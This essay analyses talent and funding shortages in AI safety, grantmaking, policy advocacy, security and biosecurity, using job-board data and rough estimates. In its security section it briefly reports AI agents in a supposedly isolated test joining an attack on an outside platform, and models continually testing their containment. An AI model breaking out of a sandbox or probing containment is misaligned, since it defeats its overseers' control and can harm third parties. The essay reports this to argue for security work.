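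The authors were also announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists, so they had a reason to emphasise the shortage. They hoped that most residents looking for work would have full-time jobs within a year. If employers hire them quickly, that will be better evidence of a shortage than the anecdotes.

Suitable candidates can look very rare when a job has several requirements, and how rare they are depends partly on what the employer is willing to teach. Suppose 300 people apply for a job with three requirements, including commitment and knowledge of AI safety. If one in five applicants meets each requirement, and meeting one does not affect the chance of meeting another, only 2.4 applicants would be expected to meet all three. If the employer is willing to teach the new hire about AI safety, the expected number rises to 12. The real increase would probably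 be smaller, because committed people are more likely to have studied the subject already.

*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* attributes the problem to the job market rather than the candidates. It describes people with useful skills who apply until they have done all they can, then take jobs in other fields because they need an income. Both this account and the employers' can be true, since a person can have valuable skills and still not suit any of the vacancies.

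### Which skills leadership jobs require

Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 349 positions with titles such as director, chief or head. These required very different skills from AI safety and security postings as a whole.

| Skill | Leadership postings | All postings |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52% | 14% |
| Operations | 36% | 19% |
| Policy | 34% | 24% |
| Research | 9% | 43% |
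| Information security | 6% | 19% |
| Software engineering | 3% | 21% |

The research figure may be too low, because the board tags only the main skills for each job. Almost half of the leadership postings had no management tag, although most directors presumably manage someone. Still, the gap is too large for incomplete tagging alone to explain, and it suggests that research experience is rarely the main thing employers want when they advertise for a leader.

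Weronika Zurek, who wrote *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, believes that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are current or former researchers, though she has no statistics. She knows of a few organisations that have searched for a leader for a long time. She also points out that a shortage of leaders can be hard to see, because a researcher may take over out of duty when nobody suitable applies. The organisation then has no vacancy, but it has lost a researcher and may be badly run.

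### Experienced people from elsewhere

Some experienced managers think employers create the shortage themselves. One, who had led teams of more than 20 people and was approached about several senior operations jobs in 2022, found many of the descriptions unappealing. Some of the jobs consisted mostly of setting up routine processes or doing whatever the existing leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that a person without a technical background would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions, which a good candidate for chief operating officer would probably expect to help make.

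Someone involved in hiring for such jobs replied that this account overstated the problem and that the arguments for recruiting outside effective altruism were weak. Neither the account nor the reply included figures. An employer could learn more by asking people it approached why they didn't apply.

Zurek made a similar argument about field-builders, writing that there were close to no pools of experienced candidates outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they don't belong to a single professional community and their job titles rarely mention field-building. A later commenter still found the claim astounding and pointed to environmental, labour, religious and voter-registration movements. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, is more than 130 years old and has chapters in every US state.

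The later commenter was right that the original statement was too strong, and a difficult search isn't the same as a shortage. Someone who has built local chapters for a large movement could probably build a network of student groups, but would be less prepared to advise a researcher on which laboratory to join. At least one AI safety organisation hired a senior professional with no experience in the field, who reportedly learned enough within weeks and greatly improved its work. One success doesn't show how often this works, but organisations that have searched for months have little reason not to try hiring outsiders.

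### Are founders scarce?

An organisation that doesn't exist yet can't advertise for a founder, and existing employers have little need for one. In the 2018 survey, leaders chose founder skills more often for effective altruism as a whole than for their own organisations. Topaz and colleagues list founders among the hardest roles to fill, based on what senior people in the field told them rather than a count of failed searches.

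The main argument for a shortage of founders is that AI safety rewards them too little. In business, people who start or lead organisations usually gain pay and status for the risk they take. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that AI safety founders take similar risks but gain little more than they would as technical researchers. It also suggests that people who devote their careers to reducing risk may dislike taking risks themselves, but this explanation is speculative, though plausible.

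Would-be founders also need credibility before a funder or incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) will support them. They usually earn it through research, so a capable organiser may never get the chance. In that case, the field would have enough potential founders but too few ways to support them, and encouraging more people to become founders would achieve little.

Some evidence points away from a severe shortage. MATS reports that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have founded AI safety organisations. That is a high rate for a programme that trains researchers, though it counts two co-founders of one organisation twice. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the organisations survived or did useful work.

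Zurek found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and knew of no incubator that had published anything about a shortage of promising founders. She guessed that people start a few dozen organisations a year at most, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. She still thought the field could probably use more founders, but the evidence doesn't settle the question. Incubators could help answer it by publishing how many applicants met their standard, how many places they left empty and how many of their organisations were still operating after two years.

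More founders could also make other shortages worse. Three groups of ten may need three directors and three people to run operations, while one group of 30 might manage with one of each. New organisations are still worth the extra staff if they do work that existing ones can't or won't do. If they would do much the same work, someone who could found one may achieve more by helping an existing organisation grow.

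## Grantmaking

A new organisation usually needs a donor before it can hire anyone, and grantmakers work out where donors' money should go. 80,000 Hours labelled the role a key bottleneck in June 2026. While recruiting for the role, staff at Coefficient Giving argued that a shortage of grantmakers is now holding back the whole of AI safety.

### What a grantmaker does

Grantmakers judge applications by looking into the plan and the people, and recommend grants to someone who can approve them. They can also reshape a proposal, for example by suggesting a larger budget or making later payments depend on early results. After the grant, they often advise the organisation on strategy and introduce it to possible hires.

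Other grants start with the grantmaker. Coefficient Giving's job description for grantmakers includes headhunting founders, incubating projects and designing new grant programmes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) says the grantmaker usually finds a gap in the field, recruits a strong founder to fill it, then helps the new project start quickly. One gap he lists is the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies. This work takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals to make room for it.

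Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, gives the example of a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger, and eventually gave him and a colleague $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on proving mathematically that software does what it should. The founders say they would probably not have aimed so high without the grant. Theorem has since raised money at a high valuation, which shows that investors are interested but not yet that it has made AI safer.

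### The case for more grantmakers

The argument for working in grantmaking begins with how few people do it. A rough, low-confidence count in March 2026 put the number of full-time AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60 worldwide. They had directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. If 45 people directed $400 million, each directed about $9 million on average, enough to pay 36 researchers $250,000 each for a year.

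Muehlhauser adds that good opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to investigate them. He expects a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he says, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

The best evidence for this comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made $40 million of grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025. Its headcount tripled over roughly the same period, giving it three grant investigators. Mendel reports that the grants continued to do about as much good per dollar. If the team had been running out of good projects, the additional grants should have done less. But this assessment is the team's own, and the grants are too recent to have shown many results.

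Grantmakers also seem hard to replace. When Mendel received his offer, Coefficient Giving told him it had no other candidate left, and Muehlhauser says its hiring rounds routinely end with fewer hires than planned. According to Mendel, the technical jobs are hard to fill because they need people who could succeed in research, and most of those people don't want to leave it.

Muehlhauser expects the shortage to get worse, because dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

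### One more grantmaker or one more researcher

Even if all of this is true, a grantmaker who moves $30 million doesn't add $30 million of good. The invented figures below use years of an average funded researcher's work as the unit for the gain.

| Adjustment | Researcher-years gained |
|---|---|
| The new grantmaker moves $30 million, at $250,000 per researcher-year | 120 |
| Colleagues would have moved half of it that year anyway | 60 |
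| The other half would have waited a year and lost a fifth of its value | 12 |
| The extra grants do half as much good as average ones | 6 |

On these numbers, a person would do more good in grantmaking unless their own research would add more than six average researchers would. The result depends most on how much value money loses while it waits to be spent. If a year's delay loses only 3% of the value, the gain from grantmaking falls to 0.9 researcher-years, slightly less than an average researcher would add. If unspent money keeps accumulating and nobody uses it in time, the delay loses all of the value and the gain is 30 researcher-years. Grantmaking therefore looks best to people who expect the decisive years for AI to come soon.

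In a comment on Mendel's post, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that Mendel had obviously had far more impact by funding dozens of projects by capable people than he would have had by doing research himself. That is probably right if most of those projects depended on him, though the researchers can also claim credit for the same results.

### Why keen young applicants don't fill the jobs

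The blogger Scott Alexander had asked under an earlier post why charities short of grantmakers didn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, answered that the charities needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of work experience. Replying to Muehlhauser, Alexander said that employers should state this in their job advertisements. Otherwise, he said, thousands of people would put a lot of effort into applying, only to learn that the employer had never wanted them. He no longer urged his friends to apply.

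Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell. He named four people his team had hired straight from university or around graduate school, all of whom moved a lot of money within 18 months. But the team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell then clarified that grantmakers needn't be senior, although senior people were much scarcer. So part of the shortage comes from a lack of supervisors, which also limits technical research.

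Alexander also named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people part-time, sometimes including Alexander, to spend a month or two moving millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if that works.

Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, or its next project might be less valuable than other uses of the money. It might also have only recently become able to spend more, or be waiting for someone to review it. Only the last two reasons have much to do with staff time. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund responds to applications, while his new hires would mostly develop strategy and find founders. His answer is fair, but it narrows his claim to a shortage of people who can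 create good projects, and funders can support established groups without waiting for such people.

Other applicants were angrier. One commenter doubted that any of these jobs drew fewer than ten qualified candidates and called the application process humiliating. Mendel had said his team would probably lower its standards slightly, but that lowering them a lot would do diffuse long-term harm. He conceded that this might be the wrong trade-off.

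The spring 2026 round aimed to hire at least ten people across five teams, and Coefficient Giving extended the deadline by a week because too few had applied. For some vacancies, it wanted specialists in US policy, China or information security. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, an update from around September, still describes staff time as the main limit on Coefficient Giving's impact, but doesn't give the number of people hired in the spring.

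Beginners can now try grantmaking through the fellowship stream described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, where they help lead grant investigations and plan new projects.

### Doubts about the shortage

One of Muehlhauser's commenters divided an estimated 1,400 people working on AI safety by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. At around ten staff per organisation, a figure the commenter got from the AI model Claude, each grantmaker would have about three organisations to assess, many of them asking for renewals. The commenter expected a grantmaker to be able to handle more.

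A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison is with people who could work in the field if someone funded them. The commenter answered that this group could include almost everybody, and that abundant money might be a reason for grantmakers to move into direct work. The ratio can't settle the matter, because evaluating three new organisations may take more of a grantmaker's time than renewing thirty grants. The number of good proposals that funders reject or delay for lack of time would be more useful.

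Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in 2026 raises a bigger doubt. Its grants for technical AI safety, security and field-building came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, and it expected the year's total to pass $1 billion. To reach that total, it shortened its investigations, made larger grants and let most go ahead with the approval of one person besides the investigator. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. It also approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after first speaking to him.

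A funder can therefore spend much more without a matching rise in staff. AI tools may also help. A biosecurity researcher quoted in Coefficient Giving's *How we use AI to speed up our work* says the tools have made his work five to ten times faster. The more money existing staff can grant, the less convincing it is to credit each new hire with tens of millions of dollars. New grantmakers probably add the most value on small or unfamiliar projects that are time-consuming, and how much they add depends on how good those projects are.

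Part-time grantmaking could fill some of the gap. One commenter on Mendel's post, a critic of Coefficient Giving's technical grants, thought most of its grantmakers lacked a detailed understanding of the hardest alignment problems. The commenter had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who did understand them. Many of them didn't want to give up research but would consider directing some grants alongside it. Another commenter pointed out that funders in other fields routinely pay outside reviewers.

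More grantmakers also won't help if there is nobody to fund. Muehlhauser acknowledged that founders are scarce too, but argued that grantmakers can find more by searching longer. Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind to look for founders, especially among staff at AI companies. It is also hiring specialist headhunters, according to the recruitment post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, so people other than grantmakers can do some of this work.

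Organisations can spend a lot of money without adding many people, by buying computing power or raising salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to do both. Computing power can allow research that wasn't possible before, but higher pay may mostly move senior researchers between groups. The amount granted is therefore a poor measure of how much money the field can use well.

The small number of funders also limits what an extra grantmaker can change. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's funds. An extra grantmaker at Coefficient Giving can broaden the range of work it considers, but is still constrained by its donors' preferences and its managers' judgement. Someone who disagrees with both could do more by advising other donors.

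Grantmakers who have never worked on a campaign may find it hard to tell a good advocacy group from a bad one, and critics think too few grantmakers have that experience. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, to build a US policy team. The hire adds knowledge of policymaking, though running a think tank is different from organising a campaign.

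### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The expected wave of donations became more concrete in November 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out where the donations might come from. The table adds the foundation that controls OpenAI.

| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
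| Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly after spring 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Founders may have to wait a year to sell, and can withdraw the pledge |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Already making grants |

These sums depend on share prices. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

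OpenAI has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reported that the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in the summer, so some of its staff could already afford to donate.

The OpenAI Foundation is an example of how slowly a wealthy funder can make grants. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It then hired more staff. By early December 2026, it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

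Much of this money will go to other causes. Only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial programmes includes work to reduce AI's risks. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, including arts groups and news organisations. Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes global health and animal charities hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff.

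Whether funding grows faster than staff depends on how fast donors give and what share goes to AI safety. Anthropic's fund and its employees' matched pledges total $144 billion. If donors pay out 5% of that a year and 10% of the payout goes to AI safety, the field gains $720 million a year. If they pay out 15% and 30% of the payout goes to AI safety, it gains about $6.5 billion a year. The table adds these sums to a rough figure for 2026 and assumes that the number of grantmakers later grows by half.

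| Situation | AI safety grants a year | Grantmakers | Grants per grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $400 million | 45 | $9 million |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | 60 | $20 million |
| Later, slow giving | $1.9 billion | 90 | $21 million |
| Later, fast giving | $7.7 billion | 90 | $85 million |

If giving is slow, modest hiring is enough to keep up. The forecast of a much worse shortage depends on a scenario close to the last row, and nobody yet knows how Anthropic's employees will give. People who train as grantmakers because of these pledges risk a repeat of 2022, when money promised by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX disappeared after people had left their jobs to start projects with it.

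### Earning to give and small donations

Each extra donation does less good as total funding grows. If returns to funding are logarithmic, a rise from $400 million to $1.2 billion a year cuts the value of another dollar to a third. A donor who gave $50,000 in 2025 would have to give $150,000 in 2026 to do as much good. If funding reached $7.7 billion a year, they would have to give almost $1 million. These figures apply to a donor who supports the same mix of work as the large funders.

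The new fortunes have also made ordinary earning to give a weak way to increase AI safety's total funding, especially for anyone who could do one of the jobs the field struggles to fill. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, and they have pledged an estimated $23 billion of shares. That averages almost $9 million each, before the company adds up to three dollars for every dollar they give, while someone who donates $50,000 a year for 40 years gives $2 million.

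Small donors can still do things that large funders can't. An organisation that evaluates AI companies needs money from people with no stake in those companies, and a private foundation faces legal limits on funding political work. Muehlhauser acknowledged that money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants.

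That advantage may not last, because Anthropic's employees will be able to fund many of the same projects once they can sell their shares, though evaluators may not want their money. A small donor who has found a promising project has good reason to give before spring 2027, while a few thousand dollars can still determine whether someone starts it.

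## Government policy, advocacy and information security

Funders can create a research post in a few months, but it takes longer for someone to learn how a bill gets through a Senate committee or how to keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data centre. People mostly learn these things in government, on campaigns and in the security industry, and few people with that knowledge have worked on AI safety.

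### Who can take a policy job

Policy work includes legal research, writing an AI company's internal rules and advising officials. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people in these jobs may need to know which agencies exist, how regulation works, when a proposal has a chance and when to compromise. People pick up much of this by doing the work and can't easily learn it from reading, so employers often expect an internship or a previous job in government.

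Someone who has worked in Congress knows which committee would handle a bill on government testing of AI models before release, who would draft it, and whether it could pass as part of the annual defence bill. Without that knowledge, a person who understands the case for testing equally well may write a better report that nobody in Congress uses.

Location and formal requirements narrow the pool further. People who work on US policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on EU policy in Brussels. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and others require a law or policy degree. A talented researcher in London may be ineligible for a job in Washington even if it has few good applicants.

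Someone eligible for a government job may still be easy to replace, because the department may have plenty of qualified applicants. If few of them think much about catastrophic risks, the value of taking the job depends on how differently a longtermist would do it. In a junior post with little discretion, the difference may be very small.

Technically strong candidates often don't know how government works. Someone who has watched funders choose policy projects also said that many people who understand the arguments about advanced AI have no policy experience, and that many people with policy experience don't know the technical side. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports high demand for people with both technical knowledge and policy experience, and for experienced political operators, but its data are unpublished.

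There is little public data on hiring at policy organisations. The fullest public account dates from 2023, when think tanks, nonprofits and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop their own research agendas. Zurek was less certain about policy than about any other part of the field. One reason may be that so much of the work happens in private. Charbel-Raphael (2026) argues in *The invisible side of AI governance* that a huge part of the work that mattered took place inside ministers' offices and international bodies, while public writing mostly covers press statements and open letters. Career advisers who rely on the public record will miss many of these jobs.

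Training programmes provide a little more evidence. Zurek found 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, which together take perhaps several hundred fellows a year. Topaz and colleagues had counted only two programmes that prepare people for government policy work, probably because they classed most of the others as research. Most of the fellowships Zurek found had plenty of applicants, but at least a few left places empty, possibly because too few applicants met the basic requirements. Some technical fellowships leave places empty too, though.

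### Demand for government evaluators

Many government jobs in AI are technical. The table shows the skills employers asked for on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026.

| Employer | Postings | Policy | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | 39% | 54% | 33% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 75% | 40% | 12% |
| AI companies | 645 | 14% | 37% | 39% |

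The institute tests AI models, so it asks for software engineering nearly three times as often as other public institutions do, and for research more often than AI companies. Bills before the US Congress would create more work of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also put government evaluators inside AI companies.

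If a US regulator advertised as many jobs as the UK institute did, it would be looking for about 215 people over three years. The technical AI safety field had only about 600 people in 2025, some of whom couldn't meet US citizenship rules. The regulator would also compete for staff with AI companies, which pay far more, and with independent evaluators such as METR. Hiring an evaluator away from METR would add little to total testing, though a government evaluator might have legal powers that METR lacks.

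A law could therefore cause a severe shortage of evaluators quite suddenly, but such a law may never pass. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, so people would have some time to train after a vote. Learning to evaluate models is reasonable even before a vote because other employers already want the skill. Preparing only for a US government post is riskier.

### Researchers and advocates

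People who think governments must restrain AI companies disagree about whether the field needs more policy ideas or more people to advocate for the ideas it has. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued for more advocates in a 2025 series of posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. Using public job titles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or about 3.6 researchers per advocate.

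He argued that this is backwards because policy research has no effect until someone persuades officials to act on it. He compared it to a building site, where one surveyor can help 1,000 carpenters work efficiently but is of little use to one carpenter. He listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed but nobody had drafted in detail or promoted to lawmakers.

Under the logarithmic rule, if research and advocacy are equally important and tractable, one more advocate adds 3.6 times as much as one more researcher. The existing split would be right only if research were 3.6 times as important or tractable as advocacy. Because some researchers also brief officials, Green-Lowe reduced the ratio to about 2.8, assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as full-time advocates.

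A current headcount is more informative for advocacy than for research because advocates have to start again whenever an official changes jobs or an election replaces a committee.

But the count covers only people who publicly say they work on AI governance. It omits government employees, who write much of the legislation, and Green-Lowe's own ten staff. The claim that good ideas have no champions in politics is also weaker now that members of Congress have put forward three major proposals.

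Green-Lowe partly blamed the people who decide what to fund. He estimated that the main AI safety grantmaking teams had the equivalent of 19 academic-style thinkers and five political advocates. Only one person clearly qualified as an advocate, and he reached the other four by counting each of 15 less experienced people as a fraction of an advocate. The imbalance would therefore remain even if his count were somewhat off. It's less clear that the imbalance caused the funding decisions, because funders might prefer research for other reasons.

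### Why one meeting isn't enough

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar argument based on experience in Europe and at international bodies. It cites an experiment in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective known ways to change people's minds, moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A 30-minute meeting with a busy minister's adviser will probably change almost nothing. Officials start to treat a problem as a priority after hearing about it repeatedly from people who seem independent of one another.

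If that is right, funders make a mistake when they reject a second advocacy group because another one already covers the same institution. The second and third groups may be what makes the first one effective, so returns could rise while there are few advocates, unlike in research, where a second paper with the same result adds less than the first.

Few people seem to do this advocacy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives a guess of perhaps five people in France who meet policymakers and journalists about these risks. It also cites a count of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. One person can sometimes achieve a lot. The essay credits a single employee of the campaign group ControlAI with organising a cross-party group of Canadian MPs and triggering parliamentary hearings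 on superintelligence. Successes like this are easier to remember than meetings that led nowhere, and it isn't yet clear what the hearings will change.

Political action may have very large benefits. The essay quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is and 19% under a strong international agreement. These figures are guesses, and they reflect the value of the whole agreement, not how much one more advocate would raise the chance of reaching one.

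### People, money or organisations

Nobody seems to have published careful figures for the number of AI safety lobbyists in 2026 or their total spending. The July essay still relied on Green-Lowe's 2025 ratio. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the AI safety policy field in Washington as only a handful of advocacy organisations with a narrow range of tactics. That fits the earlier count but isn't precise enough to show whether staffing has grown.

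The available figures suggest that advocacy groups lacked money more than people. Green-Lowe's group closed because it couldn't raise enough to pay its staff. At the time, he wrote that it was unusually easy to hire experienced people in Washington, since many Democrats, moderate Republicans and dismissed civil servants were looking for work. One closure is weak evidence, because funders may have thought the group was ineffective. But someone with the right skills who wanted to lobby for AI safety in 2025 could easily have failed to find a paid job.

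Tax law contributes to the problem. Ordinary US charities can do only limited lobbying. Social welfare organisations can lobby without limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible and private foundations find it harder to support them. Coefficient Giving made one notable grant of this kind in 2024, $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation. By comparison, it gave more than $36 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group.

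Political action committees, which spend money on elections, have since become active on AI. Their advertising mostly reaches voters, so it doesn't replace people who can explain a bill to the staff drafting it. Leicht expects a large influx of political money and warns that only a few groups could use it. Giving them too much too visibly could provoke opponents and make candidates avoid the subject. The field may then need founders of new organisations, especially organisations that both Republicans and Democrats trust, more than additional lobbyists at existing ones.

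More advocacy could also do harm by turning AI safety into a partisan cause or locking in badly designed rules. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that inaction is worse if the chance of catastrophe is close to 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% has much more reason to wait for better proposals.

### What experience in politics teaches

One could reply to Green-Lowe that feedback in politics is too weak for experience to teach much. When a bill dies, the advocate can't tell whether it was because they made a poor case, a committee chair lost an election or an unrelated crisis took up legislators' time. People can therefore work in politics for 20 years and become more confident without getting better at choosing a strategy.

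*An Activist View of AI Governance* itself makes part of this reply, arguing that grantmakers can't learn which governance projects work because whether civilisation survives advanced AI is a single outcome that arrives too late to guide anyone. The same difficulty applies to advocates, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also calls the effect of advocacy "mostly illegible". One critic of Green-Lowe's proposal said that the politically experienced people he had seen seemed to make more mistakes, and that after a short period of learning, general ability predicts performance better than political experience does.

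But advocates get quick feedback on smaller tasks. They find out within days whether a staff member returned their call, and within weeks whether an office agreed to sponsor an amendment. Full-time advocates can try a pitch dozens of times and drop the parts that lose people's attention. They also learn facts that they couldn't work out through intelligence alone, such as which two senators won't work together.

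The reply is therefore strong against anyone who claims to know from experience which political strategy will prevent a catastrophe, but much weaker against hiring experienced people to carry out a strategy. A newcomer who wants to be an advocate can learn a lot in a congressional office or on a campaign, including one unrelated to AI.

Standards bodies such as ISO are a less glamorous place to learn. Large companies employ people full-time to sit on these bodies' committees and influence technical rules. Safety advocates seldom do this work because it is slow and tedious, so one who is willing to could be unusually useful.

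### Why AI companies guard model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without paying for the training. They can also retrain it so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The company that trained the model can't shut off a stolen copy the way it can suspend a customer's account.

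Theft would also weaken efforts to slow down. If a company delays a release because its model is dangerous, a thief can use the model anyway. If a government wants to use a technical lead over its rivals to do safety work, a rival that steals the weights can quickly erase that lead. Since freely available models eventually catch up, security usually only delays the spread of a capability, and the benefit depends on what people do with the extra time.

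Information security was the most common requirement in AI companies' postings on the 80,000 Hours job board. It appeared in nearly half of them (314 of 645), compared with about one in eight postings elsewhere. Only about a sixth of the companies' security postings also required research skills, so the work is open to people who wouldn't get a research job. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds very few programmes that train people for AI security.

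The field may not be short of security staff even though these programmes are missing, because AI companies pay well and can hire from banks, technology companies and intelligence agencies. An engineer with ten years' experience protecting a bank's systems doesn't need a fellowship to learn security, and may need only a few weeks to learn what is different about AI. Shortages are probably worse at nonprofits and regulators, which pay less, and among the few specialists who can defend systems against a determined state.

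### When AI finds the flaws

Zurek thought new training programmes for AI security would probably be valuable, but only if AI models didn't change the work too much. She was thinking of Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company delayed its public release.

Finding security flaws has become much easier. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, but if that share has held steady while the total doubled, the number they exploit has also doubled, to around 1,400.

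Repairs haven't kept up with the rate at which AI finds software flaws. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. The true rate could be higher, because some of the reports may have been recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger recording it.

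A software flaw becomes harmless only after someone has confirmed it, written a fix, checked that the fix doesn't break anything else and persuaded users to install it. Suppose a team can find ten flaws a month and fix ten. If AI lets it find 200 and fix 20, the backlog grows by 180 a month. The team would then gain nothing from another person who looks for flaws, but more than before from someone who can fix them safely.

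Installing fixes in a hurry can cause problems too. The Associated Press reports that the US director of national intelligence blamed an outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, November 2026). Organisations need people who know their systems well enough to decide which fixes can wait.

Attackers also have AI tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports a marked increase in attacks since September. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen. Most organisations therefore need more staff who can do familiar work competently, rather than a brilliant hacker.

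AI companies also have to defend themselves against their own models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stopping such attacks requires people who understand both network security and how AI agents behave, and hardly anyone had reason to learn both a few years ago. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its strongest models now continually test its containment, so AI already does some of this work.

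AI currently seems to raise the need for security staff while making one traditional specialty, searching code for flaws by hand, less valuable. The extra need may not last, because models that can find flaws are increasingly able to write and test the fixes. The case for security work is therefore strong for an experienced engineer who can start at an AI company or a regulator next month, but less certain for a student who would need four years of training. Such a student would do better to learn how to run and redesign whole systems than to specialise in finding bugs.

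## Biological, nuclear and less-studied risks

Most recent career advice for longtermists concerns AI, so the most neglected jobs may lie outside it. Pandemic prevention is the strongest candidate, and 80,000 Hours called it a key bottleneck in June 2026. In an interview recorded in August 2025, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity work at Open Philanthropy, said that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies for the worst biological catastrophes. In 2026 his colleague Chris Bakerlee counted about 160. According to *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, perhaps fewer than 30 of them work on defences that would still help once a dangerous pathogen was spreading. The difference between the two totals may reflect different definitions as much as growth.

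Governments spend far more on disease than these numbers suggest. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026 and cites a 2024 estimate of about $130 billion a year worldwide for preventing and limiting outbreaks. But it describes work on the most catastrophic pandemics as especially neglected.

### The case for engineers

Most people who entered this part of biosecurity had studied biology, medicine, epidemiology or public policy. Bradshaw (2021), in *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, argued that the field now needed people who could design physical things, most importantly better masks and other protective equipment, followed by ways to clean the air in buildings. Monitoring for new pathogens also needs engineers, because it requires better equipment for collecting, processing and sequencing samples.

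An attacker could choose from an enormous number of possible pathogens, but there are only a few ways into a human body, mainly through the lungs, mouth and skin. A good mask works even against a pathogen nobody has identified, whereas scientists need to know which pathogen they are targeting before they can develop a vaccine. Engineers can also improve masks without learning how to make a disease more dangerous.

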